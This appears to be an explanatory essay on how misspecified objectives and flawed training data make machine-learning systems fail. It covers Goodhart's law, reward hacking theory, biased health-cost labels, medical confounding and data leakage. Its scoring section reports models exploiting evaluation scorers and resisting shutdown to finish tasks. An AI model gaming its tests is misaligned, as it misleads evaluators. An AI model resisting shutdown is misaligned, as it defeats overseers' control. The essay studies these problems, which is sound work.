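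The letter-sorting machine's problem arises here too, because each token takes time and electricity. On GSM8K, the first 256 tokens reduce the risk by about 0.0028 per token, and the next 1,792 reduce it by about 0.000016 per token. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the time and electricity for each token are worth an amount between those two figures, a budget of 256 tokens beats both an immediate answer and a budget of 2,048. Rational value risk leaves out time and electricity, so it ranks the 2,048-token strategy as more rational even when the extra reasoning gains less than the resources it uses are worth.

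## When the stated objective is not the real one

The owner of the example shop wants profit, but suppose the owner rewards the ordering program for revenue because the till records revenue automatically. Expected daily revenue from an order of $q$ units is $5q-q^2/40$, which is highest at $q=100$, so the program orders 100 units. The shop then takes in 250 a day on average and pays the supplier 200, leaving a profit of 50, where an order of 60 would have earned 90. The program's model of demand is correct and it has found the best order for its objective, so the whole loss of 40 comes from the choice of objective.

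Revenue is a proxy here, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people actually want. It is a reasonable choice because revenue and profit rise together up to an order of 60 units. A weak program that only increased the order from 20 units to 60 would raise profit from 50 to 90. A stronger program continues to 100 units, and profit falls back to 50. When people optimise a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they introduced it to measure. Researchers often call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

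Revenue stays at 250 for any order of 100 units or more, so the program's objective does not favour ordering 100 over 1,000, even though ordering 1,000 would lose 1,750 a day.

### Objectives that leave something out

Revenue omits the cost of stock. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study when such an omission is bound to do harm. Their model describes the state of the world by $L$ numbers, called attributes, each measuring something a person values. The person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. A constraint $C(s)\le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible, and $C$ also rises with every attribute, so at the limit, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent receives a proxy that rises with $J < L$ of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. It then changes the world gradually, staying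 within the constraint, and raises the proxy as far as possible.

If this process converges, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, so the process would not yet have converged.

This need not be disastrous if the floors are high enough to be acceptable. The main theorem gives the condition under which it is disastrous. Suppose that for every utility level $u$, however low, the set of possible states with utility at least $u$ is compact, which here means bounded. Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary. If the set is not compact for some $u$, an agent can optimise some proxy to its limit while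 utility keeps returning to at least $u$.

Compactness follows from a version of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

or roughly the utility it yields per unit of resources. It is enough that each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, that $U$ and $C$ are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that every attribute always uses up at least some minimum of resources. The agent then keeps moving resources from places where they have become very valuable to places where they are worth almost nothing.

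Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only advertising revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1, the other two start at 7, and none of the four can fall below 0.

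| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy raises utility until all four attributes reach 5. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 but lowers utility by 1.86, and in this example the loss stops there. The theorem's unlimited loss requires an omitted attribute that can keep getting worse and keep freeing resources as it does. Which real harms meet this condition is an empirical question.

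One solution is for the agent to leave unchanged every attribute that the stated objective omits. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility. But the agent would have to avoid side effects on many things that nobody has listed for it.

Another solution is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help in the worst case, where an agent might sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny increase in the proxy, and the only safe response is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which reduces omitted attributes only when doing so increases the proxy. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small increases in the proxy raise utility. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two attributes about 0.07, so the original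 proxy is the right one. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the agent.

Combining both methods leads to the best possible state, given further assumptions about the shapes of $U$ and $C$. In either interactive version, the agent must also move slowly enough for the person to react and not interfere with the person's changes. The larger difficulty seems to be that someone has to know the sensitivities of all the attributes, including community well-being, which was left out because it was hard to measure.

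An objective can also go wrong by including too much. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the real goal earns a large reward $M$, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn $M$ again. The proxy adds a reward of $M/20$ for being at a stepping stone on the way to the goal. Staying there earns $M/20$ at every step, which averages more than earning $M$ rarely, so an agent that maximises the proxy stays at the stepping stone and never reaches the goal.

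Small errors in the objective are less dangerous in the shop than in the stepping-stone example, where a small bonus changes the agent's whole course of action. If the shop's program maximises profit plus a bonus of 0.1 for every unit stocked, it orders 62 units and earns 0.1 a day less than the maximum profit. The loss is small because the order shifts smoothly with the bonus and profit is nearly flat around its peak.

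### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask which proxies are safe whatever the agent ends up doing. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected total rewards. Revenue and profit are hackable, because an order of 100 beats an order of 60 on revenue and loses to it on profit. An unhackable proxy may miss a difference between two policies, but it never gets the order wrong.

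One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot simply picks a set of rooms. If the robot can also act at random, this proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.9, scores 0.9 on both measures, while cleaning only the kitchen, for certain, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner.

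This is an instance of the paper's main theorem. Among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions ranks all policies as equal. Expected total reward is a sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. By adjusting its probabilities, the agent can change those frequencies slightly in any direction the environment allows. If the proxy and the true reward rank policies differently, and neither ranks them all as equal, some such change raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem, but with a finite list of policies, at least one useful unhackable proxy exists.

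Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if it fails to reward a very good policy that the agent would never find, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. An agent may also never hack a hackable proxy. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

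*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, which compares the optimised policy with the one people were using before. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the old policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the old policy did. Suppose the shopkeeper had always ordered 50, for a profit of 87.5. Revenue and profit differed by 100 every day, so they are perfectly correlated in the shop's records, but maximising revenue would cut profit to 50. If the shopkeeper had always ordered 10, for a profit of 27.5, the correlation would still be perfect, and maximising revenue would nearly double profit.

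The owner therefore can't judge from past correlation whether the proxy is safe to maximise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy corrected by its method is not hackable in this weaker sense. This guarantees a result no worse than the old policy's, which is a low standard if the old policy was bad.

### Health cost in place of health need

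Health systems in the United States use software to choose patients for programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool, using its scores and patients' costs and medical records. The tool was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much patients' care would cost.

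The data cover 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so by this count Black patients were 26.3% sicker at the same score.

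The tool was good at its stated task of predicting costs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that its predictions were equally accurate for Black and White patients. But the relation between cost and illness differed between the two groups. Black patients in the sample averaged 1.9 active illnesses and $8,442 in annual costs, or roughly $4,400 per illness. White patients averaged 1.2 illnesses and $7,540, or roughly $6,300 per illness. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower spending on Black patients to unequal access to care. A tool that predicts spending accurately will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient.

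By the study's calculation, removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The doctors' review seems to have made little difference, since Black patients made up 18.2% of those in the programme.

Later work supports changing the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite Obermeyer and colleagues among the evidence that training on the true outcome, where possible, improves predictions and reduces racial inequity. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used the same data to test a method for spotting a distorted label early. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels, using a racially balanced sample of only 1,024 patients. The better label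 is still a proxy, because the hospital wants to help the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show that giving a model more information can make matters worse if the label is wrong. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $X$ the inputs the model already has and $Z$ an extra input. Write $\hat Y_X$ and $\hat Y_{X,Z}$ for the best predictions of the proxy without and with $Z$. Then

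$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Y_{X,Z}-Y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Y_X-Y)^2\big]\;\ge\;-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(\hat Y_{X,Z},Y\mid X)\big]$$

If the fuller prediction tends to fall as the true value rises among people with the same $X$, the right-hand side is positive, and adding $Z$ increases the error.

The paper's example is a court that wants to know who will commit another crime but only has data on arrests. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences to acquire the record, and so is less likely to offend again if neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour. But the same person is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model therefore makes it better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime. In the paper's simulations, the model with neighbourhood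 always predicted arrests better, but the model without it predicted behaviour better whenever neighbourhood had only a weak effect on behaviour. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent noise, extra information generally helps.

### Training on the real costs and doing worse

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found two applications in which training on the right objective, the natural remedy, did worse than training on a neutral one.

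A doctor might regard missing a case of pneumonia as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers often build such a ratio into the loss function, which then weights errors on pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily. Autor and colleagues call this weighted training. In their alternative, ex post weighting, the model learns ordinary probabilities without the ratio, and a formula then adjusts its outputs to reflect the doctor's priorities.

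They compared the methods using deep neural networks on chest X-rays and vision transformers on the CIFAR sets of everyday images. In each test they weighted one class 99 times as heavily as any other and trained five models by each method. They scored both methods on the weighted loss, which weighted training is designed to minimise.

| Class with extra weight | Loss: weighted training | Loss: ex post weighting | Reduction |
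|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

The worst of the five ex post models beat the best of the five weighted ones for every condition except infiltration. The effect on final diagnoses was smaller. A utility score for the classifications rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and stayed the same for enlarged heart and infiltration.

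If a learner found the minimum of the weighted loss on new cases, no other learner could do better on that loss. So the result depends on training falling short of the minimum, and Autor and colleagues propose an explanation for why weighting makes the shortfall worse. They separate learning how likely each class is from choosing what to output based on those probabilities. Weighting gives the right incentive for choosing the output but can weaken the incentive to learn the probabilities.

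With two classes, if the true probability of pneumonia is $q$ and its share of the total weight is $w$, the best output under the weighted loss is

$$p=\frac{wq}{wq+(1-w)(1-q)}$$

At a ratio of 99 to 1, $w$ is 0.99. The model then outputs 99% for a patient with a 50% chance of pneumonia and 92% for one with a 10% chance. Suppose a model can only assign 50% to everyone in a group but could learn to split the group equally into patients at 10% and patients at 90%. Learning this would cut the neutral loss by 53% but the weighted loss by only 31%, because the best outputs were already close to 1.

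The account fits the balanced image data better than the X-rays. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. Most patients' probabilities of pneumonia are probably near zero, since only 0.3% of the training X-rays showed it.

Another possible explanation is that putting enormous weight on a few images makes estimates noisier, whatever the incentives. Autor and colleagues reply that, if so, neutral training should perform better even without the final adjustment, and it doesn't. This reply isn't decisive, because even if the neutrally trained model had learned more, its unadjusted outputs would score badly on a loss that rewards inflated ones. The practical finding holds under either explanation, but it comes from two classification tasks and may not carry over to agents that act over time.

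In an earlier paper, *Modeling Machine Learning* (2022), three of the same researchers, Caplin, Martin and Marx, examined the costs of learning in more detail. They trained a pneumonia detector on the same collection of 112,120 X-rays, giving missed cases 70%, 90% or 99% of the total weight. The model's predictions became less informative when the weight was too high. They conclude that weights closer to equal would serve almost any reasonable objective better, including that of someone who cares 99 times as much about missed cases as about false alarms.

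Caplin and colleagues consider two models of the learner. In one, it picks the best option from a fixed set of ways to learn, in which case training it on the decision-maker's own objective would be right. In the other, it behaves as if learning had a cost and stops when the improvement in its loss no longer justifies that cost. The results fit the second model. The cost may reflect programmers' rules for when to stop training or how to choose settings, which themselves depend on the loss, and need not correspond to electricity or time. This evidence supports *Misaligned by Design* but isn't independent confirmation, because the authors and data overlap.

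The shopkeeper faces the same choice of method. The shopkeeper can learn the order directly, using a loss that penalizes missed sales and waste at their real cost, or learn the whole distribution of demand and then calculate the order from it. The second method has an advantage even if both learn equally well. If the supplier's price drops from 2 to 1, a shopkeeper who knows the distribution can immediately raise the order from 60 to 80, while one who learned only the order has to learn again.

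### Models that exploit their scoring

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, with some care. By 2026, it was making a leading language model's ability hard to measure. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

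The estimate of a model's ability is higher if attempts that cheated count as successes than if they count as failures. An attempt that exploited the scoring doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. METR does not regard its June figures as robust. Cheating is a separate problem from faulty benchmark items, because a test whose answers are all correct can still reward something other than solving the task.

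Such behaviour is irrational only by the standard of what the testers wanted. If a system's objective is the score, and exploiting the scorer is the surest way to a high score, then exploiting it maximises the system's expected utility. The same problem limits Qian and He's rational value risk, which relies on a verifier's judgement of each answer, so a model that gets bad answers past the verifier would have a low measured risk.

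The same thing can happen with the goal of finishing a task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models were given several tasks and warned that they would be shut down before finishing. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to complete the work. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Operators generally expect the system prompt to take precedence.

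### Agents that are unsure of their objective

If designers can't be trusted to write down the right objective, an agent could treat what they wrote as evidence about what they want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed such a method, called inverse reward design, in 2017. The agent assumes that the designer chose the stated objective because it led to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. It then considers which other objectives would have done equally well there.

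Suppose the shop's owner chose revenue as the objective when the supplier delivered exactly 50 units every day. Revenue and profit then differed by a constant, so the owner's choice doesn't reveal which of them matters. When the program later gains control of the order, it should consider both possibilities. If it gives each a probability of one half, and values a unit of revenue and a unit of profit equally, its expected utility is $4q-q^2/40$. The best order is then 80, for a profit of 80. By allowing for doubt about the objective, the program recovers 30 of the 40 in profit that it would have lost by maximizing revenue alone.

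Asking the owner would be better still. An order of 80 has an expected utility of 160 by the program's own beliefs. If it asks first, it will order 100 and get 250 when the answer is revenue, and order 60 and get 90 when the answer is profit, an average of 170. In general, writing $\theta$ for the unknown objective,

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\max_a u_\theta(a)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_a\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[u_\theta(a)\big]$$

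The left side is the value of finding out what the person wants before acting, and the right side is the value of acting now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a game in which a robot can act at once, do nothing, or let a person decide whether to allow the action or switch the robot off. As long as the person judges correctly, the robot can't expect to do better by acting at once or doing nothing than by letting the person decide.

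The argument weakens when people make mistakes. Suppose the program must obey the owner's answer, and the owner gives the wrong one with probability $e$. The value of asking then falls to $170-40e$, so if the owner is wrong more than a quarter of the time, the program expects to do better by ordering 80 without asking. The incentive to ask also disappears once the program is certain of the objective, because the two sides of the inequality are then equal. Benavoli and colleagues prove a related result for a robot that learns from a person's choices. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot always stays under human supervision. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot stays under supervision only when it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants, which a model that outputs a single best guess of the person's utility doesn't do.

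People can also look less rational than they are. Developers commonly train language models on human choices between two answers, usually without letting people say that the answers can't be compared. Someone who has to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues show that this inconsistency looks irrational to the robot, which weakens its reason to defer to the person. Their solution is to allow incomplete preferences.

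For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose that an instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh it. This avoids a problem Thornley identified in the standard theory, where a robot discriminating enough to be useful will often try to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. But absolute priority violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, just as incomplete preferences violate completeness. Benavoli and colleagues also admit that such a priority is hard to learn from preference data.

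An agent's uncertainty covers only the objectives it can consider. Suppose the shop's owner cares about waste as well as profit, but the program's list of possible objectives contains only revenue and profit. The program prompts the owner to choose between them, and the owner truthfully picks profit. With no uncertainty left about the objective, the program orders 60 items, and the shop throws away an average of 18 a day.

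## When the training data misrepresent the problem

Even if the shop's owner has confirmed that profit is the whole objective and customers buy as they always have, the ordering program can still go wrong when its records misrepresent demand. The guarantees for empirical risk minimisation don't cover such records, and more examples with the same fault only bring the learner closer to a wrong answer.

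Suppose the till fails on one night in ten and records a demand of zero. The program chooses the order that covers demand on 60% of recorded days. Any order covers the false zeros, which make up 10% of the record, so the program orders about 55.6 units instead of 60. It forgoes 0.5 a day, which is hardly worth fixing. If the till fails on three nights in ten, the order drops to 42.9 and the loss rises to 7.3. A longer record with the same failure rate doesn't correct the error, because the order only converges more closely on 42.9.

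### Records shaped by earlier decisions

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one program, designed to produce readable rules, learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and this treatment, rather than any protective effect of asthma, made their death rate lower than that of pneumonia patients in general. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

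The prediction was correct for patients who would get the same care as before. But the project's aim was to use it to decide who should get that care. The table gives invented figures for a hospital that used to admit everyone.

| Group (1,000 patients each) | Care in the record | Deaths in the record | Deaths if sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Intensive care | 50 | 250 |
| No asthma | Ordinary ward | 100 | 120 |

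A model trained on this record predicts a risk of 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for those without, and both figures are exactly right. If the hospital has room for only half of these patients and admits the half with the higher predicted risk, it sends everyone with asthma home, and 350 people die. If it admitted the patients with asthma instead, 170 would die. The hospital needs to know how much admission lowers each group's risk, which is 20 percentage points with asthma and 2 without. It can't estimate these reductions from the record, because every patient in it was admitted.

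In symbols, let $x$ be what the record contains about a patient, $a$ a treatment, and $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ the proportion of such patients to whom doctors gave that treatment. Then

$$P(\text{death}\mid x)=\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,P(\text{death}\mid x,a)$$

A model trained only on patients and outcomes learns $P(\text{death}\mid x)$, which depends on how doctors usually chose treatments. Choosing a treatment requires the separate values of $P(\text{death}\mid x,a)$ for each treatment $a$. Even those can mislead if doctors based their choices on signs of illness missing from $x$, because the patients who got the stronger treatment were then sicker to begin with, a problem statisticians call confounding.

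Testing the model on patients held back from training doesn't reveal the problem, because those patients had the same doctors. A model that correctly rated asthma as dangerous would get a worse test score.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older, simpler method. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) The researchers still decided not to try the networks on patients. They could correct the asthma pattern, but they worried about similar patterns they couldn't see. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

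Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the project's patients with a model that adds up values from separate graphs, one for each input and a few for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the other methods they tried. It also learned that asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lower risk. The original project had missed the last two patterns. They suspect these have the same cause as the asthma pattern but don't establish it.

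An expert can delete or redraw any of these graphs. This is an advantage, but the correction is only as accurate as the expert's knowledge of the true risk, which the data don't contain. Removing asthma from the inputs and retraining is less reliable, because the model could learn part of the same effect from related inputs such as wheezing.

Whether the original model needs correcting depends on its use. Caruana (2022) describes it as a good model for a health insurer, which presumably wants to know what will happen under the usual care, but says it needs repair before it guides treatment.

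A trial that assigned patients to hospital or home at random would fill in the missing column, but Caruana and colleagues point out that experimenting with care in this way is usually unethical. No hospital would send people with asthma home to count the deaths. The next best option is to record which treatment each patient received, when, and what the doctors knew at the time, and then to compare similar patients whom doctors treated differently. That works only where doctors did differ. A million more patients with asthma, all in intensive care, would pin down the 5% very precisely and add nothing about what happens at home. (Sales records have a similar gap, since they omit what customers would have bought from an empty shelf.)

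### Treatments the data hardly cover

Recording the treatments is not enough if the new policy recommends ones that doctors rarely gave. This problem arises with sepsis, a leading cause of death in hospitals. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of both.

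*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the system learned from data on 17,083 intensive-care patients. Its developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigned the patient's condition in each block to one of 750 states. They used these states to model treatment as a Markov decision process, which they solved for the policy that maximised expected survival at 90 days.

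Komorowski and colleagues reported that the recommended treatments had a reliably higher value, on average, than the doctors' own. They also reported that in a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the recommendations. Both findings came from patients whose doctors had chosen the doses without the system.

The finding about matching doses is weak evidence. Suppose a policy always recommends against giving a drug. Doctors give nothing to 900 mildly ill patients, of whom 45 die, and give the drug to 100 severely ill patients, of whom 40 die. Mortality is 5% where the doctors agreed with the policy and 40% where they didn't, yet following the policy would deny the drug to the patients who need it most. Adjusting for severity of illness removes this effect only to the extent that the records capture severity, and patients within any one of the 750 states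 will still differ.

Estimating the value of a new policy from patients treated under an old one calls for something more careful. The standard tool is importance weighting. Suppose doctors gave a high dose to 20 of 100 similar patients and a low dose to the other 80, and the new policy always gives the high dose. The estimate ignores the 80 and counts each of the 20 five times, so that they stand in for everybody. For a course of $H$ decisions, the weights multiply:

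$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,G_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\pi_0(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}$$

Here $G_i$ is how patient $i$ fared, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_0$ is the doctors' policy. The estimate is right on average if the doctors sometimes took each action the new policy would take, $\pi_0$ is known, and the states include everything relevant that the doctors responded to.

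An estimate that is right on average can still be unreliable when the usable sample is tiny. If the new policy recommends a single dose in each state, a patient whose doctors depart from it even once gets a weight of zero. If doctors choose the recommended dose with probability $p$ at each of $H$ decisions, independently of the others, only about $np^H$ of the $n$ patients count. The table applies this formula to 17,083 patients with a decision every four hours, using assumed values of $p$.

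| Length of treatment | Decisions | Usable patients, $p=0.9$ | $p=0.8$ | $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1 | 15,375 | 13,666 | 8,542 |
| 1 day | 6 | 9,079 | 4,478 | 267 |
| 2 days | 12 | 4,825 | 1,174 | 4 |
| 3 days | 18 | 2,564 | 308 | fewer than 1 |

With $p=0.5$, only four patients represent all 17,083 after two days, each with a weight of 4,096. One more death among the four would raise the estimated death rate by about 25 percentage points. Analysts can cap the weights or divide them by their total, but both methods bias the estimate while making it less variable.

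Unlike in the pneumonia case, more records of the same kind help here, but very slowly. It would take about 70 million patients to have 17,083 usable ones left after two days. More records don't help at all where doctors never gave the recommended dose, or where they reacted to something the states leave out.

The system soon drew published reviews and criticism. Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected that the complexity of medical machine learning had let many researchers work with relatively little oversight. The system's developers described it in more detail in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still described a "severe evaluation challenge"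 for learned sepsis policies in general, and proposed another way to estimate their value from existing records.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment against which to assess the AI Clinician's safety. The prescribing experiment in *Quantifying the impact* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the system's advice affects doctors' decisions. Both studies matter for deployment, but neither design can show whether patients live longer when their doctors follow the advice.

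A randomised trial could show that, but following patients forward in time without randomisation is not sufficient. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, cites a study of a different system, used to warn of sepsis, that covered over 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when alerts went unaddressed. The review correctly describes this as rare prospective evidence. But the clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so some of the difference may come from which patients they attended to first.

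A less ambitious remedy is to randomise only between doses that doctors already consider equally reasonable, and to record the probability of each. The recorded probabilities give $\pi_0$ exactly, and the random choice does not depend on how ill a patient looks. Designers can also restrict the new policy to doses that doctors often give, which keeps the weights small but rules out any policy that differs greatly from current practice.

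### Answers hidden among the inputs

Suppose a sensor on the shop's door counts customers, each of whom wants one unit, and the records contain each day's final count. A program trained on these records learns to order exactly that many units. On past days it appears to earn 150 on average, which would require perfect foresight. But the program must place real orders in the morning, when the count is still zero, so it orders nothing and earns nothing.

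*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. In one study it cites, researchers predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included whether the patient took drugs for it. A model used on new patients wouldn't have that information, and if it did, the prediction would be trivial.

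Information can also leak from the test data into training. A researcher may put different images of the same patient in both sets, so the test measures how well the model recognises patients it has already seen rather than how well it handles new ones. Copies of the same case can also end up in both sets if the researcher duplicates rare cases to balance the data before splitting it. Choosing inputs by their performance on the whole dataset also leaks information from the test data.

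Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews that identified such errors in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, which identified errors in 648 papers across 30 fields. Some reviews found problems in most of the papers they examined, including 156 of 171 in legal research and 39 of 50 in radiology.

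These totals don't give a rate for machine learning as a whole, because Kapoor and Narayanan were looking for reviews that had found errors. They regard 294 as a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. But their definition of leakage is broad. It includes test sets that don't represent the population of interest, which earlier writers didn't count as leakage. In one autism study, for example, the test set left out the borderline cases. A paper with leakage may also have reached a true conclusion from bad evidence.

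They also re-analysed the 12 papers they found that predicted civil war, tested the predictions on separate data, and shared complete code and data. Four of these contained leakage, the same four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression. With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the fourth their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The leaks affected the simple models too, but the complex ones gained more from them, so anyone choosing a model by its test score would have preferred the complex ones.

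Researchers can fix such leaks by rebuilding each input as it stood when the prediction would have been made, keeping all of one person's records on the same side of the split between training and test data, and testing only on dates later than the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form that requires researchers to justify these choices, though nobody can check the answers without the code and data. In prediction contests, an outside party withholds the test data from competitors. A company can also run its system on a small scale first, where a leak like the shop's would show on the first morning. Collecting more records would not fix that leak, because every new day's record would also include the final count.

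### Wrong labels and faulty tests

Errors in the test data can make a worse system look like the better choice, even if training went well. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports a search for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels looked unlikely given a model's predictions. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example or, in the two largest datasets, each of a sample of them. An example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with its existing label.

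The workers confirmed about half of the flagged cases. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% across the datasets, and ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10.1% for a set of quick sketches. ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition, had 2,916 errors among 50,000 validation images. These are minimum estimates, because nobody checked the examples the algorithm didn't flag. Only 1,428 of the ImageNet cases counted as errors had a clear replacement label. In the others, both labels fitted, neither did, or the workers couldn't agree.

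Northcutt and colleagues compared models on two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and found that correcting the labels did not change the rankings at the existing error rates. But on the mislabelled images, larger models scored better than smaller ones by the original labels and worse by the corrected ones. The larger models had reproduced more of the mistakes, which is possible because the mistakes follow patterns, such as confusing similar animals. The researchers calculated that if the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet rose by 6%, a small network, ResNet-18, would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Companies' own data are often messier than ImageNet, so a smaller model may be the better choice for them even if their test scores favour a larger one.

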